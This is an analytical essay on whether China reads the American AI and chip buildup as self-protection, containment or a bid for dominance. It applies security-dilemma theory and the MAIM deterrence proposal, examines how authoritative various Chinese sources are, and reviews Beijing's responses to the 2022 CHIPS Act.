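# How China reads the American AI buildup: self-protection or a bid for dominance

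## The security dilemma and the American AI buildup

Since 2022 the United States has paid companies to build domestic chip factories, restricted which advanced chips China may buy, promoted unusually large computing projects and brought artificial intelligence (AI) into its armed forces. Washington presents these measures as protection for the American economy and military. Beijing could read them the same way, as an effort to hold China back, or as preparation for a dominance bid, meaning an attempt to gain an AI lead so large that rivals could no longer resist the state that holds it. The difference matters because a government that expects a rival to gain such a lead has a reason to act before that happens.

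The American AI buildup has seven main parts. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises domestic chip manufacturing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, is building plants in Arizona. Export controls, which Washington tightened sharply in October 2022, require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain chips and chipmaking tools to China. Stargate is a private programme to build giant data centres for OpenAI. The AI Action Plan of 2025 sets out the Trump administration's AI policy, and the Genesis Mission, from the same year, applies AI and government supercomputers to scientific research. The Pentagon is building AI into drones, intelligence work and command.

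### How safety for one becomes danger for another

Such a programme can create what political scientists call a security dilemma between two states that both want to be left alone. Steps one state takes for its own safety make the other less safe, so both arm and neither gains. John Herz described how this starts in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so each gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats.

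This account doesn't require anyone to be wicked, and the British historian Herbert Butterfield made that his theme in the same years. In his view, a government feels its own fear keenly and believes it means no harm, so it cannot see why others fear it and takes their arming as a sign of malice. Butterfield thought the tragedy was that states go to war holding false beliefs about each other.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains when states get caught in the security dilemma and when they can avoid it. One of its examples is the British navy before 1914. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet that large threatened every country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. The Germans knew this well, but the British often overlooked it and objected that a German fleet could only be a weapon against them.

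Two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Jervis splits this into two questions. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of offence, and the answer drives arms races. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow, and the answer determines how dangerous a crisis is. The other variable is distinguishability, or how well an outside observer can tell a defensive or commercial measure from an offensive one. A fortress, for example, can protect an army but cannot be used to invade, while a tank can be used for both. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

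| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 comes close. | The dilemma operates, but mildly. Peaceful states can often find compatible levels of arms. Most of history fits here. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get a warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states buy defences, and aggressors give themselves away. |

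Jervis argues that an advantage for the defence only softens the security dilemma, while a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures nearly eliminates it, because peaceful states can then recognise each other.

Nuclear weapons complicate the distinction between offence and defence. When neither side can protect its cities, peace depends on each side's ability to retaliate. Missile defences then become threatening, because a state that could protect its cities could attack without being destroyed in return. Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences in a 1972 treaty for this reason, and proposals about AI use the same reasoning.

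### Spirals, deterrence and greed

In a 1976 book, Jervis set out two models with opposite implications for how a government should respond when a rival arms. In the spiral model, both sides want only safety but misread each other, and firmness makes things worse, so the remedy is reassurance. In the deterrence model, one side does want to expand and sees concessions as weakness, so the remedy is firmness.

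Jervis's 1978 article gives an example of each mistake. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that it was aimed solely at armed aggression, and Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which need worry only burglars. By that reasoning, if the Soviet Union objected to the treaty, it was admitting that it planned aggression. Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. Its leaders believed that Germany had limited and legitimate grievances, and treated Hitler as an insecure defender of the status quo. Their policy would have suited such a Germany, Jervis writes, but it helped destroy Europe.

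The spiral model applies only when the states caught in it seek nothing beyond security, as Glaser (1997) states in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*. Glaser separates these security seekers from what he calls greedy states, which would want to expand even if they were already safe. For Beijing, the question about the American buildup is then whether Washington wants only to be safe or wants something more.

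Even if China concluded that the buildup was meant for self-protection, the danger would remain. Jervis argues that the security dilemma is most severe when states can gain security only by expanding, because peaceful states must then behave like aggressors. An American government that feared China would be first to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) might bid for dominance out of fear alone. A government also cannot bind its successors, who could inherit its data centres and chip plants without keeping its promises to use them well.

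### Why AI is hard to read

Most of the American measures concern compute, the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. Training means feeding a model enormous amounts of text for months, using tens of thousands of specialised chips, until its weights, the numbers inside it, produce useful answers. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on how states should handle AI of this power, cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its performance on standard tests. Export controls are also appealing because few companies can make the best chips, and because chips, unlike ideas or algorithms, are physical objects that a government can count, license and stop at a border.

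A correlation of that kind shows why a rival would watch American compute closely, but not what the compute is for. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, help design weapons or train a more capable model. A satellite can photograph the building, the cooling equipment and the power lines, but not the software inside. Even a spy who learned that a training run was under way might not learn whether it would produce a better chatbot or a step towards superintelligence, and the company might not know either.

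The practical tests that Jervis collected for telling attack from defence work poorly for the AI buildup. Military experts between the world wars classed weapons that could not move as defensive. A data centre never moves, but engineers can copy the model it produces to a drone, a headquarters or a hacking team on another continent. States have also worried more about a rival's railways and ports when these had no commercial value. Data centres have a great deal of commercial value, so the test is almost uninformative for them. A third test is whether a state has more arms than its safety could require. In January 1939 Neville Chamberlain asked what Germany could want with further armaments when no combination of powers could successfully attack it. The equivalent question is whether the United States is building more compute than its customers will use, but nobody knows how much AI they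 will buy.

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, argues that distinguishability depends on a country's political economy as well as on the technology. The more private firms are subordinate to the state, and the more civilian and military industry are interwoven, he argues, the harder it is for foreigners to believe that a civilian technology will stay civilian. His example is how American officials view China. Since the 1990s, American policy had been to approve exports for civilian users and refuse those that would directly help the Chinese military. As officials lost confidence that they could tell the two apart, they turned to restrictions on the whole country.

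Kot does not apply the concept to the United States, but an analyst in Beijing can ask the same two questions about American AI companies that take defence contracts and plan their data centres with government help. The United States may still be easier to read, since its firms can refuse the government and sometimes do, but it is hardly transparent. When the October 2022 controls appeared, American officials insisted that the target was China's military, while one American analyst wrote that the controls would openly block China's path to becoming an advanced economic peer. If Americans with full access to the public record could not agree on the purpose of one measure, Chinese analysts have little chance of being certain about the purpose of all of them together.

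### A deterrence regime that depends on telling projects apart

In a March 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a strategy for living with the security dilemma. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. Their strategy has three parts, which they call deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

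The deterrence part is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect rivals to sabotage its project. The argument is that a state racing towards superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of the system. If it keeps control, it may gain a "strategic monopoly" that upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to its will. It might find the submarines and mobile launchers an adversary needs to retaliate, or build a missile defence that intercepts the retaliatory strike. Rivals lose in both cases, so they have reason to stop the project early.

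*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rival states also have the means to stop such a project. They could start with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or quietly degrading a training run. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, physical strikes on data centres, which the paper considers probably unnecessary, and finally wider hostilities. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. The paper concludes that if every government understands this, none will start the race. Critics dispute several steps in this argument.

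In Jervis's terms, MAIM is an attempt to shift the advantage from offence to defence. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, offence has the advantage and AI belongs in his doubly dangerous category, where offensive and defensive postures also look alike. If rivals can reliably break any project before it finishes, a bid for monopoly cannot succeed, and the result resembles nuclear deterrence, which Jervis treats as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. But MAIM does not by itself make peaceful data centres easier to distinguish from aggressive ones. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes MAIM, a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes that it poses an unacceptable risk, so a mistaken belief would trigger sabotage as readily as a correct one.

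Hendrycks and colleagues see this problem, and ask states to distinguish destabilising AI projects from acceptable use. They suggest inspections in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, under which unarmed aircraft flew over other countries' territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. They also describe an idea they call speculative, in which AI inspectors would check a data centre's code and report only whether it was building a forbidden model. Until such inspections exist, rivals must rely on spies and inference.

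### Advice that makes the distinction harder

The competitiveness chapter of the same paper recommends many of the steps a rival would watch for. It says states should secure their own supply of drones, since many depend on Chinese parts, bring AI into military command and offensive cyber operations, with human approval for the gravest decisions, and subsidise advanced chip plants at home. The argument for the chip plants is defensive and quite strong. The West gets its best AI chips from Taiwan, many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade in double digits, and China already spends the equivalent of an American CHIPS Act on its own industry every year. A country that lost its chip supply in a war would suffer badly, whatever its ambitions.

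The paper's comparison of domestic chip production to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the wartime Manhattan Project, is less reassuring. Earlier, the paper rejects a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would respond to one. A Chinese reader could fairly ask how to tell whether the chip plants were supplying such a project.

Other passages in the paper raise the same question. The paper gives preventing rivals from retaliating as an example of a destabilising superweapon, yet its competitiveness chapter opens by noting that even a state with a superintelligent design for missile defence would need the industrial capacity to build it. Chip plants and drone factories provide industrial capacity. The same chapter treats AI hacking tools as part of ordinary military strength, while the deterrence chapter treats them as the preferred means of sabotaging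 a rival's laboratory. The paper also advises states to put large data centres in remote places so that an attack would spare cities, but the Manhattan Project it warns against would also be in a remote desert compound.

Export controls also fall between self-protection and a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues treat them mainly as nonproliferation, a way to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, and Beijing has its own reasons to support that goal. But their example of a violation is a company in Singapore that reroutes chips to China, and a diagram in their competitiveness chapter lists export controls beside domestic manufacturing as a means of guaranteeing access to chips. Their conclusion likens strategic competition, which includes building domestic chip plants, to the Cold War strategy of containment.

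None of this shows that the authors want dominance. They argue against it at length and hope for détente, followed by slow development of superintelligence under multilateral supervision. But their advice has the same problem Jervis described in the British navy. A state can follow the defensive advice in good faith and still assemble most of what it would need to seek dominance.

### Three readings and what each would predict

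Beijing therefore has three possible interpretations, and it can apply different ones to different measures. It may see a factory subsidy as industrial policy and a chip ban as something more hostile. The predictions below are inferences from the logic of the security dilemma and of MAIM.

Under the competitiveness reading, an American measure is meant to build ordinary economic or military strength. Chinese leaders who saw it this way would complain about trade issues such as unfair subsidies and distorted markets. They would fund their own chip plants and modernise their forces at a normal pace. But they would see little reason to pay a large premium for independence, so they would keep buying American chips wherever these were better or cheaper.

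On the containment reading, the measure is meant to hold back China's development and keep the United States ahead. If Beijing sees it this way, one would expect it to speak of suppression and a right to develop, pursue self-reliance even when Chinese products are worse, retaliate where American industry depends on Chinese supplies, and court countries outside the American camp. Its negotiators would press Washington to lift the controls. They would have no particular reason to single out superintelligence, since a government can resent being kept behind without fearing for its survival.

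If China's leaders saw the American buildup as preparation for a bid for dominance, they would see it as a threat to survival. They would care less about the trade in chips than about what American laboratories do with them. Texts that speak for the Party or government might name superintelligence as a threat and warn of consequences. Other signs would include a crash programme to build superintelligence first, heavy spying on the leading laboratories, preparations for sabotage, measures to protect nuclear forces from AI-assisted detection, and demands for limits on, or inspections of, the largest training runs.

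These predictions overlap a good deal. A costly drive for self-reliance fits both the containment and the dominance readings, and a military AI programme fits all three. Continued purchases of American chips don't rule out the dominance reading, because a frightened government might buy every chip it could get to catch up. Silence about superintelligence is also ambiguous. MAIM works only if each side knows that the other is ready to act, so a government that meant to deter an American bid should want to be heard, while one preparing covert sabotage would keep quiet.

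## What public Chinese sources can show about the leadership's beliefs

Which of the three readings Beijing holds depends on what a few dozen people at the top of the Chinese Communist Party believe. Outsiders can't read their files and seldom meet them, so most of the evidence is what Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars publish. Very little of this enormous amount of text comes from the leadership. An authoritative source is a Chinese text that states the position of the Party or government, rather than one the censors merely permit.

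### Who clears what

*China's Forbearance Has Limits*, by the American specialists Godwin and Miller (2013), ranks Chinese texts by authority to work out when Beijing's warnings mean that it may use force. It uses three parallel scales, for leaders' statements, official protests and commentary in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. The table below extends the ranking to other sources that come up in arguments about American AI policy, and ranks each by the body that approves it for publication.

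| Source | Who clears it | How far it speaks for the leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches by the general secretary or premier; published summaries (readouts) of Politburo meetings | The top leadership | Fully |
| Government statements and white papers | The State Council, China's cabinet | Fully, on official policy |
| Foreign ministry statements and, below them, its spokesperson's remarks | The ministry | On official policy, with less weight |
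| *People's Daily* editorials and commentator articles | The Central Propaganda Department, sometimes the top leaders in person | For the Party's Central Committee |
| *People's Daily* commentaries under pen names | The newspaper desk or Party department behind the name | For that body |
| Editorials and commentator articles in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper | The military's political department | A step or more removed |
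| *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid | Its own editors, within limits the Party sets | Hardly at all |
| Think-tank reports and articles by scholars | Authors and editors, who censor themselves | Only if a leader takes up the idea |

Sources at the top of the table can be vetted very closely. According to Tsai and Kao (2013), in *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda*, Jiang Zemin, then the Party leader, had one sentence removed from a *People's Daily* editorial in 1991. The sentence said that reformers must ask whether a policy was socialist or capitalist.

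Chinese party bodies publish commentaries under pen names that look like personal names but are puns on the bodies' titles or purposes. "Guo Jiping" sounds like an abbreviation of "commentary on international affairs" and belongs to the international desk of *People's Daily*. "Zhong Sheng", which often writes about the United States, sounds like "voice of China", according to the China Media Project's guide to the names. A former propaganda official described six stages of drafting and review for such articles, and one prize-winning piece took two years and 14 edits. Gitter and Fang (2018) conclude in *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names* that the commentaries represent the views of the organ behind the name, but rank them below the newspaper's editorials and commentator articles.

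Specialists disagree about some formats. Godwin and Miller classify articles by a "special commentator" as only quasi-authoritative, while Tsai and Kao think the body behind them may outrank the Propaganda Department.

Foreign readers have the most trouble with *Global Times*. Reporters quote it as the voice of the government because it has the same owner as *People's Daily*. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) mentions a campaign to make them stop. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China, treats the tabloid as a prime example of a publication that prints what sells. In *Valedictory*, her last article as editor of the journal *China Leadership Monitor*, she also asks how much weight to give Chinese scholars. Their articles might reflect a view inside the leadership, or they might be closer to an American professor's essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which has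 no political importance until someone in power adopts its ideas.

### What the warning ladder measures

The warnings China published before attacking Vietnam in 1979 show how the ranking works. They grew sharper as the texts carrying them rose in rank. *People's Daily* published its first authoritative comment on the border dispute in September 1978. On 10 November it used an editorial, a higher format, to tell Hanoi not to turn a deaf ear to China's warnings. In another editorial on 25 December, it told Hanoi not to complain later that nobody had warned it. Chinese troops crossed the border on 17 February.

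Sharp language alone is weak evidence of what China's leaders believe, because minor commentators use the same stock warnings all the time. Godwin and Miller therefore advise analysts to look at the authority of the source before the theme. The same advice applies to Chinese statements about American AI policy. Any columnist in China can call a chip ban hegemonic, but a government statement that named an American bid for superintelligence as a threat to China's survival would be stronger evidence.

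The ladder indicates how ready Beijing is to use force in a dispute, but not what it believes about a rival's long-term aims. In September 1999 Beijing issued its clearest warnings of war over Taiwan since the end of the Cold War. They dropped off within days, after President Clinton reassured Jiang about American policy and Taiwan failed to gain a seat at the United Nations. The warnings showed that Beijing badly wanted those outcomes, but not that it expected to fight.

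### From published words to private beliefs

Even a fully authoritative text is worded for its effect on an audience. At a seminar of the Institute of Chinese Studies (2025), an Indian research centre, the chair contrasted the soft, calibrated tone of the Zhong Sheng articles with the assertive language of official Party documents. The Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym* describes one commentary that presented young Americans as potential ambassadors of friendship, but this does not show that Chinese leaders feel relaxed about Washington. Texts for domestic readers are biased the other way, towards alarm. Leaders who want the public to accept the cost of a national chip industry have reason to talk about American suppression whether or not it worries them.

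Scholars write more freely than officials, but within limits they have to guess. Chinese editors call testing these limits "playing edge ball," after the table-tennis shot that just clips the edge of the table. Scholars also compete for the leadership's attention, and Miller notes that they advance their careers by pitching ideas to leaders. A researcher who warns of an American plan for AI dominance may believe the warning. But it is also safe to publish and may attract money for the researcher's institute, while an article arguing that American intentions are harmless has neither advantage.

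The choice of what to translate can also distort the picture. In 2015 Chinese publishers put out about 10,000 magazines and more than 475,000 book titles, so a translator who looks for an alarming passage will find one. *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book by two Chinese officers, is well known abroad, but Miller lists it among the titles whose political weight is hard to judge, since some such books seem to be published for commercial reasons. The Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* criticizes American assessments of Chinese intentions for often using inadequate or distorted evidence, and an article in War on the Rocks argues that analysts have made too much of senior officials' statements about unifying with Taiwan. Some researchers have counted themes across a whole body of Chinese military articles on AI, a method less prone to such distortion than collecting quotations.

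The most serious obstacle is that the best evidence is secret. Miller describes two streams of political writing in China. Restricted internal publications carry competing views to decision-makers, and the public media then explain the decision and rally support for it. An argument among Chinese leaders about whether Washington was seeking AI dominance would take place in the internal stream, and foreigners would see at most the resulting public line. The system is so closed that when two of China's most senior generals were removed in January 2026, Beijing released too little credible information to stop many theories about the causes from circulating, according to China Leadership Monitor.

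Secrecy also hides disagreement, and China's leaders may not share a single belief. *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao* (2023) finds competing partisan voices in official and semi-official texts behind a front of unity. In October 2010 *People's Daily* ran four articles under a new pen name that attacked Western-style political reform, which Premier Wen Jiabao had been calling for. A scholar at a government think tank told Tsai and Kao that President Hu Jintao had organised the articles. The claim rests on one informant, but if it is true, the articles gave only one side of a dispute, and foreigners who read them as a settled consensus were mistaken.

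### What leaders and intelligence services look at

A separate question is how Chinese leaders would form a belief about American aims. *Knowing the Adversary*, by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, studies how other governments formed such beliefs. It uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

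Yarhi-Milo found that leaders often disagreed about which acts counted as costly signals, and read them in line with what they already thought. A costly signal is an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating, so it carries information about aims. Theorists had expected governments to watch for such signals. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, never changed his view of Soviet aims, whatever Mikhail Gorbachev did. Reagan did change his, and his private meetings with Gorbachev were critical to that change. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues had worse results when they relied on Hitler's personal assurances in much the same way.

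Intelligence services concentrated on weapons when judging an adversary's plans. In late 1937 the British military chiefs judged a German land offensive unlikely before 1939–40, because the German army would not be strong enough until then.

These cases are British and American, and researchers have no comparable archives for today's China. If the same pattern holds in China, military analysts there would count American chips, data centres and drones, and could become alarmed by the totals alone. Xi Jinping's view would depend more on what he believed about the United States before the buildup began and on his impressions of the presidents he has met. Even a sincerely alarmed article in *PLA Daily* would therefore be weak evidence of what Xi believes.

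### One attempt to collect the statements

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) illustrates the uses and limits of collecting public statements. It examines how experts and officials in both countries discussed the gravest dangers of AI. For China, Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for "general artificial intelligence", used the results to find further terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and prioritized officials and senior academics likely to advise them. Durgin translated sources that had no English version.

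The search found several Chinese warnings about advanced AI. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default be catastrophic. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggested that a future superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. A national standards committee told companies to be cautious with any model able to deceive people or copy itself. The paper concludes that experts in China and the United States seem to share an understanding of some concrete dangers.

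Wasil and Durgin call their method subjective and say it was not meant to be systematic. They had only public statements to work with and looked only for those that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that respected people in China can voice such fears in public, but not how many do. The collection is also subject to the translation problem, since four of its five quotations from Chinese scientists came from one website, *Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety*, whose editors had already picked out what would interest foreign readers.

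The most vivid quotations came from individual scientists, who are near the bottom of the ranking. The official text is drier, and the same standards document is much more specific about censorship than about runaway AI. It requires companies to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row, or five times in a day. None of these quotations concerns American aims, and a scientist who fears that AI will escape human control may have no opinion about whether Washington wants to use it to dominate China.

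### How far a statement should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes it possible to say how weak a piece of evidence is. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China's leaders hold the dominance reading. Beijing then publishes a statement accusing the United States of using AI to preserve its hegemony. Leaders who held the dominance reading would be 95% likely to approve such a statement. But leaders who thought that Washington only wanted to hold China back would probably approve it too, so the analyst puts the likelihood at 85% if they do not hold the dominance reading. The new estimate is

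(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.880 ≈ 32%.

The statement has moved the estimate by two percentage points. Now suppose that, instead of issuing a statement, Beijing does something expensive, which it would do with a likelihood of 60% if its leaders held the dominance reading and 20% if they did not. Then the estimate becomes

(0.60 × 0.30) / (0.60 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%.

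The strength of each piece of evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is about 1.1 for the statement and 3 for the act. This difference is a reason to study revealed threat perception, meaning what a government seems to fear, judging by its actions that require sacrifice rather than by its words.

Chinese media repeat a line once the leadership has set it, so the tenth repetition adds almost nothing to the first. Counting ten such statements as independent evidence would raise the estimate to about 57%, which is too high.

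A missing statement can be more informative than a published one. If Beijing left out the expected accusation of hegemony, the same numbers would cut the estimate from 30% to about 13%. Analysts of Chinese media look for such changes. For years the newspapers listed China's "four modernisations" in the same order, with agriculture first. In February 1981 industry moved to the front. Nobody explained the change, but Miller notes that the newspapers used the new order consistently, which showed that it was deliberate.

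### Costly acts have domestic motives too

However, governments also spend heavily for reasons unrelated to foreign threats. Chinese chip subsidies bring factories to provinces that want them and money to politically connected companies. If such motives made the act 50% likely, instead of 20%, even for a leadership that did not see the American buildup as a bid for dominance, the estimate would rise only to 34%, barely higher than after the statement.

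This objection is sound, but it is easy to abuse. The hawks in Yarhi-Milo's account could explain away a rival's reassuring acts as products of its economy or domestic politics, so they never had to revise their opinions. One safeguard is to write down the likelihoods before the act occurs. Another is to ask who in China would lose from the act. A subsidy has few influential opponents. An order that kept Chinese AI companies from buying better American chips would help Chinese chipmakers but hurt some of the country's most prominent firms. Leaders would need a stronger reason to give it.

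An expensive drive for self-reliance fits both the dominance reading and the containment reading, so its cost alone doesn't show which one China's leadership holds. If such a drive were 90% likely with the dominance reading and 70% likely without it, observing one would raise the estimated probability of the dominance reading from 30% to about 36%. A larger increase would require a Chinese countermeasure that a government afraid only of being held back would have little reason to buy.

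## The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022

The CHIPS and Science Act pays companies to build chip plants in the United States, as many governments do for industries they care about. It also limits what those companies may build in China. Beijing objected to both parts, and the different terms it used for each are the best evidence of how it read the act.

President Biden signed the act on 9 August 2022. It provided $52 billion for chip programmes, including $39 billion in grants to chipmakers and their suppliers, according to SEMI (2022), an industry association. Companies could also claim a tax credit worth 25% of what they invested in American plants. In its public headline for the signing, the White House promised lower costs, more jobs, stronger supply chains and a law that would "Counter China", as the lawyers Pan-Giordano and Zhou (2022) point out in *The CHIPS and Sciences ACT of 2022*.

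The money comes with conditions that American officials call guardrails. A recipient may not spend its grant on a chip plant outside the United States. For ten years after the award, it may not materially expand most kinds of chip manufacturing in a "foreign country of concern". Congress named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, of which only China has a large chip industry. A recipient also may not do joint research with certain companies tied to those countries, or license technology to them, if doing so raises national security concerns. A company that breaks the conditions can lose its entire award.

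In September 2023, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails for CHIPS for America* set out the details. For advanced plants, a material expansion is one that adds more than 5% to capacity through new cleanrooms or other floor space. Plants that make legacy chips, the older kinds used in cars and household appliances, may grow by up to 10%, and by more in limited circumstances. Companies may keep their existing Chinese plants running and upgrade the equipment in the normal course of business. A few months later, the department issued *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*, an amendment clarifying that the rule also covers entirely new plants.

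### What Beijing said in August 2022

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022* (2022) records Wang's answer to a reporter's question about the act the day after it was signed. He complained of "huge subsidies" and of terms "limiting relevant companies' normal investment and trade in China", and called the act another example of American "economic coercion". But he said that "How to develop itself is the US's own business", as long as the US followed World Trade Organization (WTO) rules and did not undermine "China's legitimate development interests". He added that no "restriction or suppression" would hold back China's technology.

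That concession is more informative than the complaints, because Wang was not in a conciliatory mood. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan a week earlier, and in the same briefing Wang accused Washington of trying to use the island "to contain China". He did not use the word "contain" for the CHIPS Act, although "suppression" comes close.

On 18 August, commerce ministry spokesperson Shu Jueting called the restrictions on companies' business in China discriminatory and said Beijing would take "forceful measures" to protect its interests when necessary, according to SHINE's *China strongly opposes U.S. chips bill*. She also said the act would distort the global chip supply chain and disrupt international trade. Wang had used almost the same words eight days earlier, so the two statements are better counted as one piece of evidence.

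Two Chinese trade bodies, the China Chamber of International Commerce and the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, distinguished most clearly between the act's subsidies and its guardrails. In a joint statement reported in *New US chip subsidy bill poses threat to global economy* (Cheng, 2022), they called the act "a typical industry-specific subsidy" that broke the WTO principle of non-discrimination. They also objected that it singled out particular countries, so that companies would be "forced to adjust their global development strategies", and that the phrase "country of concern" gave American officials almost unlimited discretion.

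The China Semiconductor Industry Association, a state-backed group with 744 member companies, said it was "deeply saddened", warned of "chaos" in the industry and asked Washington to "correct its mistakes", according to Che's *Tech war*. Its vice chairman, Yu Xiekang, said the act was meant to help China's rivals, according to Bloomberg's *China Attacks US Chip Handouts While Warning of Market Slowdown* (2022). Yet at a conference in Nanjing that week, he told Chinese chipmakers to do more research "while at the same time always insisting on opening up to external cooperation", according to Global Times' *Chinese ministry says US chip law violates international trade rules* (2022). An industry that expected an American bid for dominance would be unlikely to take that advice, though Yu's members also had a commercial interest in keeping their foreign suppliers.

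The complaint about subsidies concerns trade, as the competitiveness reading predicts. The complaint about guardrails concerns China's right to develop, which fits the containment reading. None of these statements presents the act as a threat to China's survival, but that is weak evidence against the dominance reading because few people in any government were thinking about superintelligence in August 2022. ChatGPT came out three months later, and Wang's answer did not mention AI.

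China's response to another American subsidy gives a rough indication of which part of the act bothered Beijing more. The Inflation Reduction Act, which Biden signed a week after the chip act, gave tax breaks to buyers of electric cars assembled in North America. When a reporter asked Shu about it on 22 September, she expressed China's "concern", cited two WTO principles and noted that other members were worried too, according to the transcript from MOFCOM (2022), the commerce ministry. She did not say that China firmly opposed the law, as she had said of the chip act, and she promised "measures" without calling them forceful. The milder tone would make sense if the guardrails were what had angered Beijing. But chips also matter more to China's plans than the American car market does, and Beijing may have been content to let Europe and South Korea lead the protest.

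### Do the guardrails only stop leakage?

The American argument for the guardrails is that taxpayers are paying for factories at home, and their money should not end up funding factories in China. The most direct way that could happen is for a company to spend its grant abroad, but a separate provision of the act already forbids that in every foreign country. The ten-year limit on expansion in China therefore needs another justification.

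The best argument for restricting what a subsidized company builds, and not just where it spends the grant, is that money is fungible. Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on a plant in Ohio and $3 billion on one in China, and the US government gives it $2 billion for the Ohio plant. The company can spend the whole grant in Ohio and still free up $2 billion of its own money to spend in China. A rule about where the grant is spent would not cover that.

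But a company could also spend the freed money in Germany or Malaysia, and the act allows that. The 5% threshold is also the same for small and large grants, whether or not the grant had anything to do with the Chinese project. And the restrictions on joint research and licensing cover knowledge, which could reach a Chinese company without any transfer of subsidy money.

The guardrails can still be read as defensive. If the act is meant to secure chips for a war, it makes little sense to subsidise a company while it moves more of its production to China, the likely adversary, which could seize the plants or threaten to close them. This would explain why the limit on production applies to China but not to Germany, though it explains the limits on research less well.

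American officials also went beyond the defensive argument. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in a U.S. Department of Commerce release that the guardrails would "help the United States stay ahead for decades to come". Under the containment reading, the United States aims both to stay ahead and to hold China back. Holding China back is at least a foreseeable effect of the act. ICWise, a Shanghai consultancy, estimated that the act would cut China's capacity by 180,000 large wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month by 2025, according to another article in the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* series.

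Still, the guardrails are a mild form of containment. They do not restrict Chinese chipmakers' own plants, and they let foreign companies stay in China. Any company can also avoid them by declining the Act's funding, but companies could not opt out of the export controls that followed in October 2022.

### A familiar subsidy or a forced choice

China's leaders have good reason to see the act as ordinary industrial policy, because China supports its own chip industry on a similar or larger scale. Its main chip fund, which Chinese investors call the Big Fund, began in 2014 and buys shares in chip companies with money from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors. The fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion, somewhat more than the American grants. Local governments add their own funds, cheap land and tax breaks, so the total is hard to establish.

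When China's diplomats accuse Washington of a double standard on subsidies, they are complaining of hypocrisy rather than expressing fear, and they more or less concede that American subsidies resemble China's own. At a WTO committee in April 2025, they recalled that the United States and two other members had declared in 2020 that very large subsidies should be presumed harmful unless the government paying them could prove otherwise. Washington had then given $7.86 billion to a single chip company. Kanth (2025), in *Trade*, reports that the Americans refused to apologise for protecting their supply chains from "a problem of China's making".

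Some of the fear in this exchange was on the American side. In December 2024 Washington opened an investigation into what it called China's targeting of the chip industry "for dominance" (Thompson Hine, *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation on China's Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry*, 2024). It meant dominance of the market for legacy chips, not the lead in AI that a bid for dominance would seek. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which lobbies for American chipmakers, argued to the investigators that Chinese subsidies had already led to excess capacity and dumping in steel, solar panels and batteries, and that chips were next (SIA, 2025). Each government described its own subsidies as a precaution and the other's as an attack, much as Butterfield would have expected.

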